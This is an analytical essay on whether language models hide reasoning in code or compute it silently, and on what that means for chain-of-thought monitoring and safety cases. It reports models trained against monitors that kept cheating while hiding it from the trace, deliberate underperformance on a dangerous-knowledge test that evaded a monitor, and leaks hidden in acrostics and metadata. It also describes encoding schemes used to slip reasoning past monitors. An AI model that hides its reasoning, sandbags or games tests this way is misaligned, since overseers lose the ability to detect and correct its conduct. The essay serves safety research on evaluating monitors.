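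But its text did not contain the code. When Schulz and colleagues decoded the twelve-move answers, they recovered 21% of the states from Qwen3-235B and 6% from GPT-5-nano, where guessing would give 50%. The results are below chance because a sentence that doesn't begin with one of the relevant words counts as wrong, and the models seldom began sentences that way. A more lenient method, which skipped those sentences, found a completely correct sequence in at most 8.8% of Qwen3-235B's three-move answers, while three random guesses would all be right 12.5% of the time. Qwen3-235B also wrote about 4.5 of the relevant sentences per answer whether it had 3 states to record or 12.

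If the code had produced the gain, answers with more decodable text should have been right more often. Schulz and colleagues compared answers of the same sequence length and found no such link in either model, although their estimates do not rule out a weak one.

The scheme might also have helped by making the model write more before it answered, giving it more positions for silent computation. Schulz and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-235B at twelve moves, where the gain was largest. Without mentioning a code, they asked the model to answer the unrelated question in full and then give the final state. It was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the matched baseline and 58.3% for the first-letter scheme. Writing more therefore doesn't explain the gain in this case. They didn't run the same check on GPT-5-nano.

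Their best guess is that the instruction gives the model a procedure to follow. A model trying to encode one state per sentence may go through the moves one at a time as it writes, even if it never puts the states into the sentences. They say this is untested and suggest checking whether answers with more of the relevant sentences are more accurate.

The evidence against a code is also incomplete, because the decoding looked only for the scheme in the prompt. Qwen3-235B may have recorded the states in some other way. That seems unlikely, since the model largely ignored the scheme it was given, but pairing its text with a different sequence of moves would test this directly.

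Much of the gain here came from a better description of the task, rather than from silent or coded reasoning, the two explanations people usually consider. If the scaffold explanation is right, the rest came from an instruction that changed how the model reasoned silently. A baseline can't distinguish these explanations if it differs from the test condition in more than the code.

### Three training studies

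Researchers have also looked for hidden reasoning in models trained under pressure to hide something. Two such studies are *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) and *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025). Anwar and colleagues list both, along with the GPT-4.5 result, as early signs of steganographic capabilities. A third study is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). Later papers have given different names to what these three studies found.

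| Study | Its own term | Term used by Schulz and colleagues | Term used by Karpov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Gaslighting |
| Skaf and colleagues | Steganographic chain of thought | Encoded reasoning | Ciphered reasoning |
| Mathew and colleagues | Steganographic collusion | Steganographic messaging | Dog-whistling, plus some steganographic messages |

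Baker and colleagues trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought. The penalised reasoning disappeared from the trace, but the bad behaviour continued. According to Karpov, the model cheated on automatic tests for code and gave the monitor invented reasons for leaving a test unimplemented. Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody showed that the model used the altered trace for computation. Skaf and colleagues likewise say that the study didn't show that the text hid any information the model needed. The model may have made the decision to cheat in its activations, since that decision needn't take many steps. "Obfuscation" is a fair word for what happened to the trace, because it doesn't imply that the reasoning is still there.

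Skaf and colleagues wanted to demonstrate steganography, which Baker and colleagues hadn't done. They call a trace steganographic to a particular monitor if the monitor can't detect the reasoning and the model uses specific tokens in the trace to solve the task. They distinguish this from internalized reasoning, their term for silent computation while the model writes. Their monitor was a program that searched the trace for forbidden strings.

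In Skaf and colleagues' main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tracked a coin through a series of flips, and training penalised it for writing "heads", "tails" and their obvious abbreviations. It learned to write R and L instead. The researchers tested whether it relied on these letters by writing the start of its reasoning trace for it on 320 problems.

| How the trace began | Accuracy |
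|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 98% |
| "Flip 1:" with no letter | 98% |
| "Flip 1: R" | 56% |
| "Flip 1: L" | 55% |

If a fixed letter is wrong on half the problems, a model that always continues from it will score about 50%. These results imply that the model recovered from a wrong letter only about one time in eight. That is good evidence that the model computed through the text, and since the letters don't have their ordinary meanings, this computation counts as encoded reasoning.

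The text was hardly concealed, though. A person who saw a coin problem followed by R, L, L, R would soon work out what the letters meant. Schulz had already excluded such cases in an earlier paper, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), by leaving "simply reusing words in a constructed language" out of his definition of steganography. Schulz and colleagues call the traces in Skaf and colleagues' study legible in one place but use the study as an example of illegible reasoning in another. Skaf and colleagues did define "steganographic" relative to a monitor, and a string search couldn't detect the letters. But a reader who takes the word in its usual sense, as text that looks innocent to anyone, will think they showed more than they did.

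The coin result was also hard to obtain. Only one of three training runs succeeded, and the model learned faster when the prompt suggested a substitution. Skaf and colleagues take this as weak evidence that current models would struggle to find such codes on their own.

Skaf and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in a story know, and penalised it for writing certain names. It began to use initials, nicknames and other substitutes, including for names that had never appeared in training. They didn't test whether the model needed these substitutes to reach its answers, and it could already do the task reasonably well before training. Some of the supposed codes look more like damaged reasoning. In one trace, the model treats "Mixology" as a possible person's name and debates what the question could mean. In early runs, the model also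 wrote names in lower case, apparently because the prompt had asked for lower-case answers, and this avoided the penalty. Skaf and colleagues removed that instruction. This is another case where behaviour that came from the prompt could be mistaken for the model's own invention.

Mathew and colleagues studied models that pass information to each other while an overseer watches. Schulz and colleagues class the result as messaging, which involves no computation through the text. Karpov adds that OpenAI's o1 mostly used slanted but legible text when it colluded, but that models could, when prompted, hide messages of up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick out one of 24 possibilities. Mathew and colleagues' term, "steganographic collusion", describes this well. Readers misunderstand the result when they treat a model's ability to send a hidden message as proof that it can also reason through hidden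 text.

### A case where the text carried the computation

Schulz and colleagues did find a case of steganographic reasoning without any special training. GPT-5.5's score on the 24-step coin problem rose from 46% to 92% when it could record the coin's states in its answer to a packing puzzle. In the puzzle, the model has to make 24 random attempts at packing a set of items and then pick the best one. Since the attempts are supposed to be arbitrary, the model can use them to record the states without making its answer worse.

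The prompt explained the code and included eight worked examples. GPT-5.5 recorded the correct state at all 24 positions, while the other eight models fell to chance accuracy before the end, most within the first few positions. The no-CoT prompt also described the coin task, so GPT-5.5 didn't have the unfair advantage that the encoding instructions gave GPT-4.5.

Schulz and colleagues had no condition in which GPT-5.5 wrote filler, so part of the gain could come from having hundreds of extra positions. Filler would have to raise accuracy by 46 points to explain all of it, far more than most measured gains from filler. They also ran error injection only on the models they had trained, not on GPT-5.5. The trained models that had learned the same puzzle mostly continued from a corrupted state, so GPT-5.5 was probably reading its text too.

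They also trained models on the puzzle with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final state of the coin and a low suspicion score from a monitor. The prompt still explained the code, but the reward didn't depend directly on using it. Qwen3.5-397B got every final state right by the thirtieth training step, and also learned to record all the intermediate states correctly. A much smaller Qwen model stayed near chance. So a large enough model can learn to use a hidden code simply because it helps with the answer, at least when the prompt explains the code. The code wasn't well hidden in Qwen3.5-397B's text at that point. The monitor gave the text an average suspicion score of 5.2 out of 10, compared with 1 to 2 for ordinary answers to other questions.

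GPT-5.5's success didn't extend to ordinary text. On the shell game, none of the eight frontier models Schulz and colleagues tested beat its no-CoT baseline while keeping the code inconspicuous. GPT-5.5 did beat its baseline when it could write an openly meaningless string of code words. Schulz and colleagues suspect the packing puzzle is easier because the model doesn't have to think about the cover text when it records a state.

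### Covert text compared with 400 dots

Karpov's *NEST* includes the filler baseline missing from the GPT-5.5 test. He asked five Claude and GPT models to answer an everyday question while hiding their reasoning about a separate arithmetic, equation or maze problem in the first letters of their sentences. He set the difficulty separately for each model, aiming for about 90% accuracy with plain reasoning and 30% with an immediate answer. He kept only problems that the model had solved with reasoning and failed without it. In the filler condition, the model had to write 400 dots before its answer.

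An attempt counted as a success if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering immediately and when answering after the dots. The success rate was usually zero, and it was 11% or less for every combination of model and problem type.

Even 11% wouldn't be evidence of a code. If a model gets a certain kind of problem right 30% of the time however it answers, the chance that it succeeds with the covert text and fails both other attempts is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. An analysis therefore also needs to count the cases where the dots succeed and the covert text fails, as Karpov's did.

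| Model | Only the covert text succeeded | Only the dots succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov's abstract says that the filler baseline dominated for every model and type of problem. That is too strong for GPT-5.4-mini, since 11 against 14 is close to an even split. The rules also favoured the filler dots, because a covert answer counted only if the monitor noticed no hidden reasoning. The comparison shows that the models couldn't reason covertly without the monitor noticing, but the covert text may still have helped them.

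Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least 128 of about 150 problems after writing dots, though it had failed all of them when it had to answer immediately. That doesn't fit Karpov's statement that accuracy with filler was low by design. The model may have written out its reasoning anyway, as it did when Baherwani and colleagues tested it with filler. If so, many of those answers came from the written reasoning rather than from the dots.

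When Karpov gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of eight single digits to hide, it recorded all of them correctly every time, and the monitor rarely noticed. This task again involved hiding a message, which went much better than hidden reasoning did, so the models' difficulty wasn't in writing the code.

### Controls for a claim of hidden reasoning

Someone who claims that a model reasoned through hidden text needs to exclude the following explanations.

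| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the baseline the same description of the task, without asking for a code | The encoding instructions made the task clearer |
| Use problems the model fails with no written reasoning | The model can work out the answer silently |
| Have the model write filler or ordinary text of similar length, and check that it contains no reasoning | Extra positions, or the act of writing, improved the answer |
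| Decode the text and compare the result with chance | The model never used the code |
| Change an encoded value, or put the text under another problem | The model writes the code but doesn't read it back |
| Compare every attempt on the same problems, then repeat with a larger sample | The gain came from luck or selection |
| Show the text to a reader who doesn't know the code | The reasoning is encoded but not concealed |

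It is easy to overlook how answers were selected. On the ten-step coin problem, Schulz and colleagues found one case in which covert text appeared to beat the no-CoT baseline. GPT-5.5 got all 49 covert answers right, compared with 45 of 50 immediate answers, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers had excluded covert answers that looked suspicious and kept every baseline answer. This was also the only significant result for covert text among eight models, on a problem that GPT-5.5 usually solves without a chain of thought. They don't treat it as evidence of steganographic reasoning.

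A monitor that judges whether text looks innocent also needs testing, because one that passes everything would make any code look well hidden. Schulz and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary answers and on answers with digits or random words added at the front. With its standard prompts, the monitor passed at least 94% of the ordinary answers and at most 4% of the altered ones. A string search like the one Skaf and colleagues used passes nearly everything once a model has found a new word that the search doesn't cover.

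When nobody knows the code, researchers can't decode the text and change a value, but they can place the text under a different problem or measure Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap.

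## What the confusion does to safety claims

Developers also draw conclusions from what a trace doesn't contain. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for believing that a system won't cause a catastrophe. So far, developers have mostly argued that their models lack the necessary abilities, but that argument fails once a model gains them. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz proposes an argument that relies on traces instead. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't carry out a plan to copy itself off the company's servers without written reasoning, and that a monitor would recognize that reasoning. The developer then concludes that if no such plan appears in the trace, the model isn't carrying one out.

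### Two premises and a gap

This argument from absence assumes that the model can't work out the plan without writing anything down, and that the text doesn't contain the steps in a code the monitor can't read. Both assumptions must hold, so ruling out every possible code doesn't help if the model can plan its escape silently.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls nearly the same pair of claims the "externalized reasoning property". For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand that trace. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, because activations only pass from lower layers to higher ones, whereas models learn to write readable traces from human text. More reinforcement learning could therefore make traces less readable without changing the architecture. A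 deeper network could also do more reasoning without writing it down, while its trace remained ordinary English.

Schulz and colleagues write that the argument requires ruling out essentially only steganographic reasoning. That is right for the case they describe, where the model is already known to need its trace. Repeating the claim without that condition leaves out a premise the argument needs.

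The argument doesn't require traces to be completely faithful. As Schulz points out, a model can pad its trace with irrelevant reasoning, or solve harmless problems without writing out the steps, without weakening the argument. The developer only has to show that the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without it appearing in the trace.

Even if both premises hold, the trace may not reveal a harmful goal. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a forum post about GPT-6 Astra, gives the example of a man plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read his notebook. He has no code, but he can still use the notebook for train schedules and the price of eggs. Similarly, a model could settle on a harmful goal in its activations, which may take very few steps, and then openly work out how to configure a network. The model needs the trace to do the task and uses every word in its ordinary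 sense, but nothing in the trace looks harmful. Korbak and colleagues concede that this can happen even on hard tasks. A developer therefore also has to show that the part of a harmful plan the model must write down would reveal the plan.

### Evidence for each premise

To measure latent reach, a developer can run the usual tests for dangerous abilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing. Schulz warns that the estimate will be too high if the model can still reason in its answer, and too low if the test leaves out filler or the model underperforms on purpose. An underestimate is worse for safety because it makes the premise look true when it isn't.

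An agent can also reason in its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's gains without a reasoning trace extend to tasks that require an immediate number, where it has nowhere else to reason. It also gives the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of a sabotage plan Astra could work out without writing down its reasoning.

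To test the premise about codes, Schulz recommends a procedure from Emmons and colleagues in which researchers give the model more and more help hiding its reasoning. They tell it about the monitor, suggest strategies, give it private space to plan, and use an automated system to improve the prompts. Finally, they train it against the monitor. With enough training, models evaded the monitor completely, so the result depends on how much help the test allows.

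Schulz argues that if a developer will rely on the monitor after release, the test should include every kind of help a prompt can provide, because a released model will probably encounter text that explains how to encode reasoning. If the monitor only has to work during testing before release, the developer can control the model's inputs, and a weaker test may be enough. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the training in such a test with the pressure from a model's ordinary training. A model might also deliberately fail to use a code it could use, or avoid exploring codes during the test so that training never rewards them.

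The evidence for the two premises isn't completely independent. A test for encoded reasoning has to use problems that the model can't solve without using its chain of thought, so underestimating what the model can solve without it can undermine the evidence for both premises.

### Four faulty inferences

A reader could easily mistake one of Astra's traces for steganography. OpenAI asked the model which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to reason about the question in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug by a window and dust in the air, and then answered correctly. The text closely resembles the garden paragraph from the coin example, but there is no reason to think it encodes anything, because the question requires recalling only one fact, which Astra can do silently, and the instructions asked for unrelated text. The same text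 would have been much more suspicious if the question had required 24 dependent steps.

People also make this mistake when a trace omits a hint that changed the answer and they take the omission as proof of steganography. Astra still omits such hints in a test that OpenAI calls "Health Queries: Patient Opinion". The added information shifts Astra's answers, but its traces give rationales that look independent of it. Rewording the traces to break a supposed code would not remove that influence. The omission also doesn't refute the argument from absence, which applies only to plans that the model has to write down.

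The reverse mistake is to treat a passed paraphrase test as proof that all the reasoning is visible. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its traces caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Picking a wrong option takes very little reasoning, so rewording Astra's traces would probably not have stopped it from doing so. A model could therefore pass a paraphrase test while deceiving its evaluators.

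Some people also wrongly treat a model's failure to learn steganography as evidence that it can do little reasoning silently. Neither Sol nor Astra could solve hard maths problems during a coding task without a monitor noticing, so they look equally safe on that test. But Astra's estimated horizon for silent mathematics is more than eight times as long as Sol's. OpenAI limits its conclusion to tasks that need written reasoning. The range of those tasks has shrunk considerably in one generation, which readers will miss if they remember only "no steganography".

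The last mistake is to dismiss a real code as ordinary unfaithfulness. So many experiments have found unfaithful traces that a reader can explain away almost any strange one. GPT-5.5's answers to the packing puzzle looked like arbitrary packing attempts, and an auditor who assumed that the model tracked the coin silently would have had no reason to look further. But the model scored at chance without written reasoning, which should have ruled that explanation out. Of these mistakes, this one most weakens the argument from absence, because a code gives the model the extra steps that its score without written reasoning suggests it lacks.

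Astra's shorthand could also easily be mistaken for steganography. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and more often uses phrases with unclear meanings. The institute thinks some of these phrases would make sense in context, and it has preliminary evidence that the traces become harder to read later in long tasks. The phrases are probably linguistic drift, but researchers could check by altering them on problems that Astra can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

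### Matching the remedy to the fault

Paraphrasing can disrupt a code in the wording but does nothing about silent computation. Its effect on codes also depends on when the developer uses it. Schulz notes that rewording traces during training could discourage a model from drifting into a private language, since the paraphraser would garble text it couldn't interpret. But the model might learn codes that survive the rewording, as two models did when Mathew and colleagues trained them to collude. Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only after release. If the model then performs equally well, it probably doesn't depend on a code that this paraphraser can break.

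Other proposals have a second model write part of the trace. If developers freeze the second model during training, it can't learn a private code, so the two models have to communicate in language that both already understand. Schulz also proposes replacing the trained model's key-value cache with that of a frozen copy as the text grows. He intends this to discourage codes, but it might also limit silent reasoning because the trained model would lose what it had stored at earlier positions, though it could still compute silently within each forward pass.

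| Remedy | Silent computation | Code in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the trace | No effect | Disrupts many codes in the wording |
| Have a frozen model write part of the trace | Little effect | Makes a private code harder to use |
| Test the model with no written reasoning | Measures how much it can do | Provides the baseline for a test |
| Read the activations | May reveal unwritten steps | May reveal values, but not whether the model reads them from the text |
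| Limit the depth of the network | Limits the number of silent steps | No direct effect |
| Keep the trace out of the reward | No direct effect | Removes one incentive to hide reasoning |
| Monitor actions | Can catch the harmful act | Can catch the harmful act |

OpenAI now uses activations in its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers, the first of which uses probes to flag suspicious internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag for further review, which could catch cases they missed. But for its frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal use of its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and relies first on an AI reviewer that reads the conversation, reasoning and tool use. A probe's warning also only identifies activity to examine, and can't be used to tell whether the model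 was reasoning silently or writing in code.

Training meant to fix unverbalized reasoning can instead teach a model to encode its reasoning. Suppose a model cheats without mentioning it, and its developer responds by rewarding traces that pass a monitor. Schulz expects that penalizing certain topics would encourage a private language for those topics, while penalizing anything suspicious or incomprehensible would encourage steganography. Even without such training, developers who fix only the problems a monitor detects will tend to keep the ones it misses.

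Developers have also accidentally let traces affect rewards. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, models that scored some of OpenAI's training runs had access to the traces, and Anthropic made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this damaged monitoring.

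### Measuring detection directly

If a monitor misses an act of sabotage, the harm is the same whether the model planned it silently or encoded the plan in its trace. One could therefore measure how often monitors succeed without determining which of the two happened. This would measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the trace. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the trace acknowledges everything that influenced the model.

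OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In some, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

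*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of these evaluations, scores the monitor's predictions about outputs by their geometric mean:

√(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating but clears only 40% of honest work scores 0.6, while one that flags everything scores zero.

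Hints need another adjustment, because a model might have succeeded without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses

score = min(*q* / *R*, 1)

where *q* is the share of successful runs with the hint in which the monitor attributes the result to the hint, and *R* is the smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused. If a model succeeds 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least half of the later successes. *R* is then 0.5, and a monitor that blames the hint in half of them gets full marks. This formula alone doesn't penalize false alarms, since a monitor that blamed the hint every time would also score 1.

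Measuring detection directly is especially useful for unfamiliar architectures because it doesn't require a theory of how the model reasons. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a Google model, and the corresponding Gemma model had similar monitorability, even though DiffusionGemma writes shorter traces and longer ones are generally easier to monitor. The result doesn't cover misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one openly available dataset meant to measure it.

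*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) goes slightly further towards a diagnosis by scoring legibility and coverage separately. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning behind the output. A cipher that looks meaningless to the reader would score badly on legibility. A steganographic trace could be fully legible and score badly only on coverage, just like a trace from a model that reasoned silently.

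The detection rate is probably the better measure for deciding whether to trust a monitor today, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when the rate falls. OpenAI found that Astra's traces were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote more short traces that left out or weakened the evidence, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, so getting Astra to write more might help there. The gap remained on the patient-opinion test and one about destructive actions. Neither finding is evidence of a hidden code, so paraphrasing would be a poor response to either.

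A rising detection rate can mislead too. In one test, OpenAI's models leaked confidential first-quarter figures, and a monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often than Sol. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuously encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics, image metadata and captions. The detection rate rose because Astra was worse at steganography. OpenAI says this didn't reflect less intent to hide the leak, and a later model could easily regain the skill.

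### Forecasts and intent

Forecasts depend on the cause as well. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form or content of its trace only 0.3% of the time when the trace was 10,000 characters long. The underlying study found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, and OpenAI considered the result encouraging. By September, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The March figure is for longer traces, which are harder to control, but the effect of reinforcement learning had clearly reversed, with Astra's control increasing during training.

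OpenAI found that this increase was correlated with Astra's ability to work without a trace. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalize the traces to any significant degree, and quite confident that the architecture isn't responsible. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes that explanation, arguing that monitorability fell too far for general gains in capability to be the whole cause. If capability gains were the whole cause, the post argues, trace monitoring would be unlikely to last another year without active improvement. A training mistake would be easier to reverse. Control over the trace also isn't a simple substitute for monitorability, since *The First Few Tokens Matter* found across 12 models that the relationship between the two depended on the type of instruction and the evaluation.

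Architecture could still matter for later models. Fortune reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own looped design than about other companies copying and extending it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A standard that required only tests for steganography would do little about the silent computation that worries these experts.

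The diagnosis also affects what people infer about a model's intentions. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy storage server. When OpenAI hadn't mentioned monitoring, a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When Astra received a message saying that such a monitor was watching, it wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks had no trace.

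*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* treats this kind of behaviour as strong evidence of "consciousness of guilt". The comparison shows that Astra responds to being monitored, which a short trace alone couldn't show. But the message also specified exactly what the monitor couldn't see, and Astra was already following an instruction to attack, so it may have taken the message as a hint about how to proceed. Merely mentioning the monitor also didn't make Astra hide its deliberate failures on WMDP. In any case, the decoy test doesn't suggest a code, because Astra left the text out and a monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack.

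### What developers claim in 2026

Developers' statements about hidden reasoning usually rest on evidence about only one of the two faults.

| Statement | Evidence | What the evidence addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no sign of steganographic reasoning in Astra | Maths problems hidden inside coding work | A code |
| OpenAI: Astra can do much more without a trace | Tests with no written reasoning, including the UK institute's | Silent computation |
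| OpenAI: Astra has more control over its trace | Instructions about the trace's form or content | The ability to omit or reshape text, which could serve either |
| OpenAI: Astra is less monitorable than Sol | How often monitors detect its behaviour | Both together, though the detailed results point mainly to omissions |
| Anthropic: rewording Mythos's traces makes little difference | A base model trained on original and reworded traces | A code in the wording |

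OpenAI's evidence against steganography comes from an experiment in which Astra had to solve a maths problem during an unrelated coding task and hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so that it would need written reasoning. Sol almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve on their own. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its traces and actions always noticed.

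This is good evidence that Astra couldn't easily hide long calculations when prompted to. But OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier, and the experiment didn't train Astra to use a code. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests that Astra could learn one if its training rewarded gradual progress. OpenAI's safety overview says the company hasn't seen evidence of steganographic reasoning, which fits the experiment better than the system card's stronger claim that its evaluations indicate Astra is unable to do it.

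OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which covers both unverbalized reasoning and steganography. Its example is a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its trace, which a model can do without steganography.
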